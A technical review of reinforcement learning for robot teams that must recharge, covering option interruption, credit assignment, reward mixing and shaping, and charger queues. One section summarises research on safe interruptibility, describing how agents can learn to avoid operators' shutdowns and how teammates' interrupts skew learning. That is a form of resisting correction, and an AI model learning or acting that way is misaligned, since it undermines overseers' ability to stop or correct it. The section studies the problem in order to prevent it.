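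An earlier paper by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions* (1998), applied the theorem to a simulated plane with a maintenance need. The plane had to observe as many sites as possible and return to base before its fuel ran out. It earned a reward at a site only if the sky was clear when it arrived, and it lost 100 points if it crashed. It had one option for flying to each site and one for flying to base. Planning with these options reduced the problem from about 24 billion combinations of situation and action to fewer than 900,000. Over 100 simulated missions, a plane that could switch options in mid-flight earned significantly more than one that finished every option. Both did better than a planner that assumed the weather would stay the same and searched for a new best tour each time it changed.

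The guarantee assumes the agent knows the true values. A robot that overestimates its later work by 30 points will leave a task it should have finished. The flight experiments offer some reassurance, since interrupts based on crudely learned values did almost as well in preliminary runs. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) proves the same result without discounting, using reward per unit of time, which is a better measure for a patrol or a warehouse that never closes.

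### Which level should take the blame for an empty tank?

An agent can learn these values only if the bad outcome counts against the decision that caused it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) shows how this can go wrong. Its MAXQ method breaks a job into subtasks and treats the value of the whole job as a sum of values for the parts. In the paper's main example, a taxi fetches a passenger from one place and delivers them to another. The top level, or root, chooses between the subtasks Get and Put, which both use a lower subtask, Navigate, to drive.

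MAXQ has much less to learn because each subtask can leave out irrelevant information. The Navigate subtask, for instance, uses the taxi's destination but not whether a passenger is on board. MAXQ needs to store 632 values for this problem, compared with 3,000 for an ordinary learner.

Dietterich then gives the taxi a fuel tank. Every move costs 1 point and uses 1 unit of fuel. If the taxi runs out of fuel before it delivers the passenger, it loses 20 points and the trial ends. The root task has a new subtask, Refuel, which drives the taxi to a filling station and fills the tank.

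MAXQ normally records every reward at the lowest level, with the movement that produced it. A move north would then usually lose 1 point, but it would lose another 20 if the tank ran dry. Navigate can't predict which will happen unless all its values depend on the fuel level, even though the best route to a given place is the same however much fuel is left. The mistake was the root's decision to set off without refuelling.

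Dietterich's remedy is to split the reward. The individual moves carry a penalty of 1 point each, and the root carries the 20-point penalty. The root then learns when to refuel, and Navigate learns only how to drive. The designer has to make this split by hand. Dietterich found this straightforward in every problem he had studied, but left finding an algorithm for it to future research. For the robot low on charge, the penalty for running out likewise belongs to the level that chose the task over the charger, and the controller that drives the wheels should never receive it.

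Even if the root task carries the right penalty, the agent may choose too late, because it normally makes a choice at the root only when a subtask ends. Dietterich therefore also let the agent reconsider at every level after every step, and proved that this can't make performance worse if the values are right. But the agent then needs good values in situations where it would not normally be choosing. A taxi usually starts a delivery where it picked up the passenger, so it learns little about starting one anywhere else. Similarly, a robot that finished every task during training will have learned little about the value of leaving one halfway through.

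### When one member of a team stops

Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019) brought options, which they call *macro-actions*, into the standard model for teams in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*. One of their test problems is a warehouse where one robot can push a small box but a large box takes two. Each robot carries out its macro-action using only its own observations, and the robots coordinate when they choose what to do next.

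Macro-actions take different amounts of time, so the robots rarely choose at the same moment. Making them choose together would waste time, because, as *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* (2015) points out, some robots would have to stand idle until the others had finished. Amato and colleagues instead add up the team's value over every combination of robots that might stop at the next step. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the chances that robots 1 and 2 end their macro-actions, the expected value after that step is, in outline,

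$$\beta_1\beta_2V_{12}+\beta_1(1-\beta_2)V_1+(1-\beta_1)\beta_2V_2+(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)V_0,$$

where the subscripts show which robots choose something new. A low-battery interrupt sets $\beta_1$ to 1. Usually the partner's macro-action has not ended, so the term that matters is $V_1$, the value to the team when robot 1 chooses again while robot 2 is still pushing. This value depends on what robot 2 does next, which a test designed for a single agent leaves out.

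Suppose the joint task is moving a large box. The first robot has 15 units of charge and later work worth 120 points, and charging will keep it away for 40 minutes. Its partner has plenty of charge and could do other work worth 30 points in that time, but it will wait by the box until the first robot returns unless it knows that the joint task is cancelled.

| What the first robot does | Box | Its later work | Partner's other work | Team total |
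|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and runs flat | 100 | 0 | 30 | 130 |
| Leaves without notice | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Leaves and tells its partner | 0 | 120 | 30 | 150 |

If the robot weighs only the box against its own later work, it leaves whether or not its partner knows it is going. When the partner doesn't know, the team would have scored 10 more points if the robot had stayed and become stranded. A single message to the partner raises the team's score from leaving by 30 points, which makes leaving the better choice.

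The interruption theorem still holds for the first robot if its values account for what its partner will do, though in practice it may be unable to observe that. Even with accurate values, two robots can make a bad joint choice if they decide at the same moment. Suppose two robots with 15 units each are working on a task worth 100 points that only one of them needs to finish, and each has later work worth 40 points. Either robot can raise the team's total from 100 to 140 by leaving, as long as the other stays. If both leave for this reason, the total falls to 80. Interrupts have then made the team worse off, which the theorem rules out for a single agent.

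### A price on changing plans

Han, Böhmer and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination*, studied interrupts in teams whose members broadcast the option they are following. An agent that always finishes its option is predictable but slow to react. If it switches whenever another option looks better, it reacts quickly, but its teammates soon can't rely on its broadcasts to predict what it will do. Each agent also learns of the others' choices one step late, so its estimate of the team's value is exact only if no other agent is switching at that moment.

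Their solution is a price, $\delta$, on ending an option. The agent treats stopping as one more choice, whose value is

$$Q(\text{stop})=\max_{o'}Q(o')-\delta .$$

It therefore switches only if the best alternative beats its current option by more than $\delta$. The effect is similar to the gap between a robot's thresholds for starting and stopping charging, but the purpose here is to let teammates plan around the agent.

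Han and colleagues compared three stopping rules in grid worlds. In one task, taxis divided passengers among themselves, and in another, agents had to surround moving prey. The table shows the chance that a taxi changes its option at any step, how many steps it takes to respond when a new passenger appears nearby, and the average reward in pursuit when each catch requires three agents.

| Stopping rule | Chance of a change per step | Steps to respond | Reward in pursuit |
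|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 10.9% | 6.86 | 5.20 |
| Switch whenever something looks better | 59.9% | 1.15 | 6.40 |
| Switch only if the gain exceeds the price | 24.1% | 1.61 | 10.38 |

Agents penalised for switching reacted nearly as fast as those that switched freely and earned over 60 per cent more reward in the pursuit task. With the penalty set to zero, they earned only 6.54, so the gain came from the penalty itself.

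None of these agents had a battery, and it is harder to set the right penalty for a recharge interrupt than for a change of passenger. In the example where both robots leave, each expects to gain 40 points, so a penalty of 50 would keep both at the task. The same penalty would also stop the robot that could earn its team 20 points by leaving to charge. A single penalty can't be right in both cases because it doesn't depend on how much the partners would lose.

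Interrupts also complicate learning, because the team has to work out whose choice led to which reward. Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2020), in *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to estimate the values of macro-actions. When training the team as a whole, they counted the joint macro-action as over as soon as any agent finished its part. So when one robot leaves to charge, its partner's training record also ends, even if the partner is still pushing. *ToMacVF* (2025) addresses this by treating ongoing and finished macro-actions separately when dividing the team's value among the agents.

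The harm an interrupt does depends on the task as well as the learning method. In *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration* (2023), each robot chooses its next destination as soon as it reaches the previous one, so the others can carry on if one goes offline. This works for exploring a building because each robot can search a room alone, but it wouldn't work for moving a large box that several robots have to carry together.

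A team can also avoid interrupting tasks by deciding about charging between them. *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (2025) describes both the usual battery thresholds and learned charging systems for mobile warehouse robots. In one approach, the decision is made each time a new task arrives. If the robot with 15 units had decided then, it could have charged first or left the box to a robot with more charge. But it couldn't have responded to an overrun once the task had begun.

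### When people do the interrupting

Operators also interrupt robots, for example to keep one from driving off a ledge or to call it in for repair. If these interrupts reduce a robot's reward, it may learn to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outdoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, though its owners care more about the ones outside. An operator who keeps recalling robots from distant jobs to protect their batteries could likewise teach them to avoid those jobs.

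Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interrupts during training don't change what it finally learns. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They model an interrupt as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, much like an option that someone else starts. The environment and the rewards stay the same, so the remaining task is to make the learning rule ignore the imposed actions.

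Two standard algorithms differ on exactly this point. Both update the value of an action by adding the reward it brought to the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next situation $s'$, whatever the agent does there, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. Suppose a robot starts a job worth 100 points, and half the time an operator calls it back midway. Without discounting, Q-learning still values starting the job at 100, because finishing is the best next action. Sarsa averages in the recalls and values it at about 50. Orseau and Armstrong modify Sarsa to correct this, using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

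Their proof for Q-learning has several conditions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any one of them to any other.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit, and the agent's corrections to its estimates shrink at a suitable rate.
- The agent goes on trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt it, while its random experiments become rarer.
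- The agent sometimes ignores an interrupt, with a probability that falls towards zero over time.

The last condition is needed because an operator who always stopped the agent at the same point would prevent it from learning what lies beyond. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of obeying at step $t$ is $1-c/\log t$, where $c$ is a constant no greater than 1. After a million steps, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interrupts if $c$ is 1, and about 0.7 per cent if $c$ is 0.1. Such rates may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot at the edge of a cliff. The first condition also fails for any robot whose battery can run out where nobody will fetch it, because it can't get from there to anywhere else.

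Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether algorithms that search for a policy directly can be made safe, as well as the case of scheduled interrupts, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. Most recharging is scheduled, and a robot that expects never to stop again will start a long joint task ten minutes before it is due at the charger instead of handing over to a teammate.

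Teams need more than a safe algorithm for each member. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car, which nobody ever interrupts, therefore learns from Adam's interrupts to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake even when there is snow on the road.

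El Mhamdi and colleagues set two requirements. Agents must keep exploring everything, and, given the situation and the actions taken, each agent's value updates must not depend on how likely interrupts are. Agents that see everyone's actions and learn a value for each combination of actions meet the second requirement with ordinary Q-learning. For example, when Adam brakes, Bob's car updates its estimate for the combination of Adam braking and its own action, and leaves its other estimates unchanged.

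Agents that see only their own actions can learn the wrong lesson from a teammate's interrupts. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents score a point if both pick the same one of two actions. If interrupts push the second agent towards action 1, the first scores less often with action 0 and cannot tell why. A robot in the warehouse could likewise learn that large boxes are a waste of time because an operator kept calling its partner away.

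The remedy is to notify every agent when any of them is interrupted, so that all can discard what they observed in that step. This works only if the chance of an interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If people interrupted every step that led to a particular place, discarding those steps would make the place look unreachable. The proofs also assume that agents see the full state of the world and store their value estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, so the guarantee doesn't cover language-model agents.

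Even where interruptibility holds, it covers only part of what operators want. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) classes it as one subproblem of *corrigibility*, which means building an agent that lets its creators correct mistakes they made in building it.

It also matters which interrupts a team's members ignore when they learn. A robot should discard the steps affected by an operator's emergency stop, because the stop isn't part of the task and has no bearing on the value of large boxes. But it should learn from a teammate's regular trips to the charger, which are part of the task and set the team back. Otherwise, it would never learn to avoid starting a large box with a robot that is about to leave.

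## How much should a learning agent be rewarded for its own upkeep?

Designers may doubt that a shared team reward alone will teach robots to recharge. The benefit of recharging comes late, and when many robots share one reward, each has trouble learning how much its own actions contributed. One remedy is to also reward each robot for its own upkeep. In the earlier example, however, a penalty of 50 points for running out of charge made a robot abandon a task that was worth more to the team than the robot's later work. Whether such a reward does harm depends on its size and form.

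### Mixing team reward with private reward

The simplest method is a weighted average. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent the reward

$$R_{\text{mix}}=\alpha R_{\text{team}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{private}},$$

where the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from agent to agent. An agent with a weight of 1 learns from the team reward alone.

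They then work out when the combination of actions that is best for the team remains a Nash equilibrium. Let $d(a)$ be the private reward an agent gains by defecting while the others carry on as before. Let $d(e)$ be the resulting change in the team reward, which can't be positive because the team started from its best result. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

$$(1-\alpha)\,d(a)+\alpha\,d(e)<0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha>\frac{d(a)}{d(a)-d(e)}.$$

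If the robot with 15 units of charge and later work worth 80 points leaves its task, the team loses 20 points, so $d(e)$ is −20. The table shows how high the team weight must be to keep the robot at its task in this case and in three variations.

| Later work | Private reward for surviving | Team change if the robot leaves | Team weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 50 | −20 | 0.71 |
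| 80 points | 5 | −20 | 0.20 |
| 120 points, of which a spare could do 90 | 50 | −70 | 0.42 |
| 99 points | 50 | −1 | 0.98 |

The designer in the earlier example added the penalty to the team's points without scaling it, which has the same effect as a weight of 0.5. That weight is too low for a survival reward of 50 and more than enough for one of 5.

The last row shows why no weight below 1 is safe in every situation. When two choices are almost equally good for the team, even a small private reward can change which one the agent picks. However, rearranging the condition shows that the agent defects only if the team loses less than $d(a)(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which limits the size of these mistakes. With a survival reward of 50, the loss can approach 50 points per decision at a weight of 0.5 but stays below 6 at a weight of 0.9.

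The condition covers one decision at a time, and Durugkar and colleagues note that there may be other equilibria besides the best one. Raising the weight doesn't remove them. The two robots that left a shared task for the charger, although both had enough charge to finish, had no private reward.

### Private rewards that helped the team

Although this analysis suggests that a private reward can at best do no harm, Durugkar and colleagues found in experiments that it could help a lot. Four simulated predators had to surround one prey on a 10 by 10 grid. Each predator had a preferred policy and received a higher private reward the more closely it followed that policy. Three of the available policies came from earlier research and could catch the prey, while the fourth was to move at random.

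The researchers searched for the best team weights with a method that chose each new set of weights based on earlier results. After 34 training runs, the best weights were near 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so every predator learned mostly from its private reward. The team then caught the prey in an average of 17.68 steps, more than twice as good as the strongest baseline. In a second task, four agents each played one note of a chord, and the best weights were much higher, at 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49. This mix scored more than three times as well as the team reward alone.

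A likely reason is that the predators received their team reward only at the end of an episode (1 for a catch, −1 for a failure), while their private reward guided them at every step. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an intermediate mix beat the pure team reward even when the private reward was for moving at random. Durugkar and colleagues leave the gap between their theory and results as an open problem.

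Applying those low team weights to a survival reward would be a mistake. The predators' preferences concerned how to do the task, and most of the preferred policies led to a catch, but a robot can earn a survival reward by sitting at its charger all day. With a team weight of 0.15 and a survival reward of 50, the robot would leave for the charger whenever this lost the team less than 283 points.

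### Two rewards for a fuller battery

A one-off penalty for running flat gives a learning robot no guidance until its battery is empty. A designer can instead reward every step that improves the robot's condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed such a reward to explain how animals learn to eat, drink and keep warm. They define an animal's *drive*, $D$, as the distance between its internal state and a set point:

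$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i \lvert h_i^{*}-h_i\rvert^{\,n}} .$$

Here $h_i$ is an internal quantity such as body temperature, $h_i^{*}$ is its ideal value, or set point, and $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply drive rises with distance from the set point. The reward at each step is the reduction in drive, $D_t-D_{t+1}$. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal, but the reward turns negative once eating takes the animal past its set point.

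Engineers had already developed a similar-looking reward for a different purpose. *Reward shaping* adds extra rewards during training so that an agent learns faster. In *potential-based* shaping, the designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the potential is minus the drive, the two rewards differ only by a factor of $\gamma$:

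$$\text{drive reduction: } D_t-D_{t+1}\qquad\qquad\text{shaping: } D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}.$$

That factor decides whether the robot acquires a second goal. To see this, add up the discounted shaping rewards over $T$ steps:

$$(D_0-\gamma D_1)+\gamma(D_1-\gamma D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-\gamma D_3)+\dots = D_0-\gamma^{T}D_T .$$

Every term in the middle of the sum cancels. If the robot goes on working indefinitely, $\gamma^{T}D_T$ shrinks to zero and only the $D_0$ term is left. That term is the same whatever the robot does, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for single agents in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of extra reward that depends on the agent's transitions may make a worse policy look best, unless it only rescales the original rewards.

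The drive-reduction rewards don't cancel completely. Their discounted sum is

$$D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2D_3+\dots\right).$$

Keramati and Gutkin derive this for paths that end at the set point, but it also holds for endless paths if the drive is bounded. The first term is the same constant as before. The second is a penalty, weighted by $1-\gamma$, for every step the robot spends away from its set point.

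Two robots that each start 25 units short of a full battery show the difference. $D$ is the number of missing units, each unit is worth one point of reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per minute. The first robot swaps its battery for a full one within a minute and then keeps it full. The second has a solar panel that exactly covers its consumption, so it stays 25 units short forever.

| Reward | Robot that swaps its battery | Robot that stays 25 units short |
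|---|---|---|
| Shaping | 25 at once, then nothing | 0.25 a minute for ever, worth 25 in total |
| Drive reduction | 25 at once, then nothing | Nothing |

Under shaping, the two robots do equally well, and the choice between them depends only on the team reward. The drive-reduction reward gives the robot with the full battery 25 more points, even if the second robot never needs the extra charge.

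For an animal, this second goal is the whole purpose. Keramati and Gutkin present the equation as proof that seeking rewards and keeping the body stable are the same objective, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, restates this as an equivalence. But a robot with no other reward would keep its battery at the set point and do no work. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival may be only a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. A robot's charge is likewise a means to its team's objective, but the drive-reduction reward still favors maintaining that charge when the team would be better off if the robot didn't.

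### How strong is the second goal?

The strength of the standing penalty depends on how the designer measures drive. Suppose the robot with 20 units of charge has a battery that holds 40 and charges at 2 units a minute. If it finishes its 100-point task before going to the charger, it runs its battery lower and reaches a full charge 9 minutes later than if it had left at once. When drive is the number of missing units, the extra penalty for staying is about 2.5 points. That makes little difference to a 100-point task, but it would stop the robot from finishing a task worth 2 points.

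Keramati and Gutkin choose $m$ and $n$ so that a given amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortage. This raises the penalty for finishing the task from 2.5 points to about 90, almost as much as the task is worth, although the robot was never in danger of missing the charger. A designer who copies an animal's drive function for a robot can therefore unintentionally create an incentive that competes strongly with the team objective.

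Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the penalty disappears because the two rewards are identical, and only the first and last internal states matter. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk between two fixed points on a hillside, in which every descent cancels a climb. They see this as the reason animals need to discount future rewards, since otherwise an animal would have no reason to prefer a safe path to one that takes it close to starvation. A team's robot doesn't need a separate reason to prefer the safe path, because if its battery runs flat, the team already loses whatever the robot would have done next.

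### The condition on end states

If an episode can end, the designer must also set the potential to zero in every end state for the shaping proof to hold, because the leftover term $\gamma^{T}D_T$ does not have time to shrink to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping adds a state's potential in one step and subtracts it in the next, but no step follows the last one to subtract the end state's potential.

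This is easy to get wrong with a battery, because running flat often ends the episode. The robot with 15 units in its 40-unit battery runs flat after 15 minutes if it stays to finish its task, which leaves it 40 units short. If the designer leaves the drive at 40 in that state, the shaping becomes a survival reward, because the leftover term subtracts $40\times0.99^{15}$, or about 34 points, from the robot's total reward. Staying is then worth 66 points to the robot instead of 100, so it leaves for later work worth 80, and the team loses 20 points.

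When the drive is set to zero in the end state, the robot receives 39 points in the minute its battery runs flat. These points only restore what the shaping took away while the battery was draining, so they are not a net bonus for running flat. The robot's total is 25 points, the same as for a robot that leaves and keeps working.

### Does shaping work for teams?

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents in a team learn at once. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved the same result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), and also proved that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria in some games. Each agent can have its own potential, so one robot's shaping reward can depend on its battery and another's on its worn gripper.

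*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why this works. Shaping shifts an agent's total reward by the same constant for every combination of policies, so no agent gains a new reason to deviate. The potential must depend only on the state, not on what the other agents do. Rewarding one agent for a teammate's success, for example by tying its reward to the teammate's battery, changes the game. The paper accepts that this can be a good engineering decision but argues that designers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a way to solve it faster.

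Designers can also revise the potential during training, for example by lowering the set point once the robots have learned to reach the charger. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews the theory in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step subtracts the potential in force when the agent left the old state and adds the one in force when it reached the new state. Many modern learners store past steps and reuse them for training. If the software updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds.

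If shaping doesn't change the best policy, its benefit must come from how the agent learns that policy. Bahrpeyma describes Eric Wiewiora's 2003 finding that, for simple learners that store values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at the potentials instead of at zero. A robot shaped by its battery level starts with low values for states with little charge, so it doesn't have to run flat many times to learn them. During training, its experience of the team reward corrects those values. The equivalence is less exact with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory the constant makes no difference.

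Shaping also preserves any flaws in the team reward. Suppose the robots train in 30-minute episodes, but a trip to the charger and back takes 40 minutes. A robot that recharges never gets to use the charge, so the best policy in training is to work until the battery is flat. Shaping would leave that policy in place, while a drive-reduction reward might correct it. This is an argument for adding a second goal, but the size of its reward would again have to be right. Training in longer episodes, or counting the charge left at the end as part of the team's result, would fix the flaw in the team reward itself.

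### Paying for upkeep by its worth to the team

Shaping doesn't help a robot tell its own contribution from its teammates'. *Difference rewards*, which Bahrpeyma traces to work by Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino in 2007, address this problem of *credit assignment*. Each agent receives the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without it:

$$\Delta_i=G(\text{everyone's actions})-G(\text{everyone's actions, with agent } i \text{ absent}).$$

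The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward by 10 points also raises the team's result by 10 points. The agent therefore has no goal besides the team's.

The difference reward for upkeep depends on who else is available. Suppose the robot with 15 units has later work worth 120 points and no spare could replace it. Without the robot, the team would get nothing, so its difference reward is 120 for leaving to charge and 100 for finishing the task. If the spare could do 90 points' worth of the later work, the team would still get 90 points without the robot. The difference reward would then be $120-90=30$ for leaving and $190-90=100$ for finishing. No fixed survival reward could be right in both situations.

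Nobody observes what the team would have done without the robot, so the designer needs a simulator that can replay the situation, or a learned estimate that may be wrong.

Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, tested a simpler form of individual credit on simulated drones with limited batteries. The drones left a base to carry out inspection tasks at random points on a grid. A mission succeeded only if they finished every task and all had enough charge to return. After each action, a drone received

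$$r=\begin{cases}E+a\mu & \text{if all tasks are done and every drone can get home}\\ E-b & \text{if all tasks are done but a drone can't get home}\\ E & \text{if tasks remain,}\end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the progress the drone's own action made on the tasks, $\mu$ is the fraction of its charge that is left, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. Li and Li compared this with a shared reward, which gave every drone the same amount.

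On a grid of 5 by 5 points, the two versions had similar success rates, and both came close to 100 per cent with ten drones and ten tasks. Li and Li then enlarged the grid to 8 by 8 and the team to 26 drones. The success rate stayed near 100 per cent with individual rewards but collapsed with the shared reward, where the drones took almost all of the 600 steps allowed. In a large team, a drone that only hovers still collects the shared reward that the other 25 earn, so it can't learn that hovering is useless.

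The results are strong evidence for individual credit, but they don't show how large the battery terms should be, because none of the experiments varied $a$ or $b$. Those terms could also reward the wrong behaviour. Waiting at the base uses no energy, so a drone that stayed there while the others finished would receive the largest charge bonus. The progress it would forgo makes this unattractive, but a large enough $a$ would outweigh that.

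### Should every agent have the same weights?

Giving all members of a team the same weights can lead them into the same mistake. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars at a junction without signals. If both put speed first, they may collide, and if both put safety first, they both wait. The two robots with 15 units each whose task needed only one of them had the same problem, since the team did best if exactly one left to charge. Giving one robot a higher weight on upkeep than the other would settle which one goes.

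In Wang and colleagues' method, each agent learns from the team reward plus its own weighted combination of guiding rewards, such as rewards for safety or for progress towards a target. A separate learner, trained on the team reward, chooses the weights based on what the agent can observe. Wang and colleagues prove that, at least for small learning steps, the team improves faster when agents' weights differ, provided that each agent gives more weight to the rewards through which it contributes most. Different weights that don't match the agents' contributions could slow the team's improvement.

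Their agents matched or beat three standard methods on most measures. In a task where two agents had to cover two landmarks, they succeeded every time, compared with 80 per cent for the best alternative. Each agent had learned to favour a different landmark. Learning in this task was stable when the individual guidance had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 relative to the team signal, but became unstable at 0.5. Durugkar's predators, by contrast, did best when private reward dominated. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a good weight for one kind of private reward can be bad for another.

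Energy use is one of the objectives in Xia and Herrmann (2026), *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The operator sets the team's trade-off between task and energy, while each agent learns its own weights for them. The agents first update their policies using these weights. The algorithm then checks how well the new policies serve the operator's trade-off and adjusts each agent's weights accordingly. An agent might come to put more weight on saving energy than its teammates do, but only because that helped the team.

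Xia and Herrmann also give each agent separate credit for the task and for energy. They compare the estimated result of the agent's action with the average over the other actions it could have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. This is close to a difference reward, except that the baseline is the agent's usual behaviour rather than its absence.

The table compares the methods on four tasks with two or three agents. The score, hypervolume, is higher when a method can offer a better range of trade-offs between task and energy.

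| Task | Joint evaluation, no separate credit | Separate credit for each agent and objective | Separate credit and learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,595 |
| Formation | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,966 |
| Reference | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 |

Learned weights raised the score by less than 2 per cent on every task, in most cases no more than the variation between runs. The methods with separate credit scored 4 to 16 per cent higher than the one without it. A designer with limited time should therefore work out what each robot contributes before tuning the weight given to its battery.

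### One learner for each need

All of these methods combine upkeep and task rewards into one number before the agent learns from them. The alternative is to train a separate learner for each and combine their recommendations. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent could satisfy each of its four needs in a different part of a grid, and its rewards were Keramati and Gutkin's drive reductions. One version had a single neural network that learned from all four needs together. The other had four smaller networks, one per need, with about the same number of parameters in total. At each step, this modular agent summed the four networks' values for each action and took the action with the highest total.

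The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well. The modular agent did as well or better with almost none, probably because each network learned from the places the other three led the agent to. It also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four internal levels far above any value the agent had experienced. The single network then managed the other three needs badly and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent coped. A modular design might also help a robot with a faulty battery gauge, since the networks for its other needs would keep working.

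The agent had no teammates and no task beyond its own needs. In a joint task, adding up the networks' values has a weakness, because each network learns the value of an action as if it alone would choose every action afterwards. Suppose one network learns the team's task, another learns a 50-point penalty for running flat, and together they control the robot when it has 15 units and later work is worth 80 points. For the first 3 minutes, the upkeep network assigns no penalty to working, because the robot could still leave in time. Once that slack is gone, it values another minute of work at −50. The task network subtracts little for a minute's drive towards the charger, because its values are calculated as if the robot will then turn back and finish. The sum is therefore higher for leaving in that minute and every one after it, even though the later work is worth more than the penalty.

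The robot therefore leaves halfway through the task, and the team gets about 78 points instead of 100. A single learner with the same penalty would have left immediately, and the team would have got 80. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the simple sum with another learner that adjusts each drive's weight as circumstances change. That learner would help a team only if it were trained on the team's reward.

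## Who charges first when several agents need the same charger?

In the examples so far, a robot that reached the charger could always use it. Now suppose two robots, each with 15 units of charge, leave at the same time for the only charger, 12 minutes away from both. One plugs in for 16 minutes while the other waits. If they are ground robots that use no power while parked, the wait only delays the second robot's later work, reducing the value of that work by about 15 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. If they are drones that must hover, the second one arrives with 3 units and runs flat 3 minutes later. A drone that may have to queue must count the wait as well as the trip, so its slack depends on what its teammates are doing.

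Queues can leave a fleet worse off than if it had never charged. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz, 2026) simulates electric vans that share charging stations with other road users. In its Madrid scenario, 37 vans shared three stations. When every van drove to the nearest station at 20 per cent charge and charged to full, the fleet scored slightly lower than one that never charged. Queueing and charging probably used up the time the vans needed for deliveries.

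Adding robots may only lengthen the queue. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a hospital with two chargers. At the rates they assume, fully recharging a robot from 25 per cent takes about 100 minutes, so two robots that run low together block both chargers for that long. Charging stations that decide which vehicles to accept face a similar problem. According to *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their choices can be "locally defensible yet network-inefficient", because a vehicle that one station turns away joins the queue at another.

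Agents that need the same charger can agree on a schedule, each guess when the charger will be free, or be trained to share it.

### Taking turns

A simple schedule charges the robot with the emptiest battery first. Latif, Gui and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Persistent Tasks*, with five simulated robots that collected items and shared two chargers. Their planner estimates how much charge each robot will have in later charging rounds if it keeps working, then sends the robot with the least charge to a charger as late as is safe.

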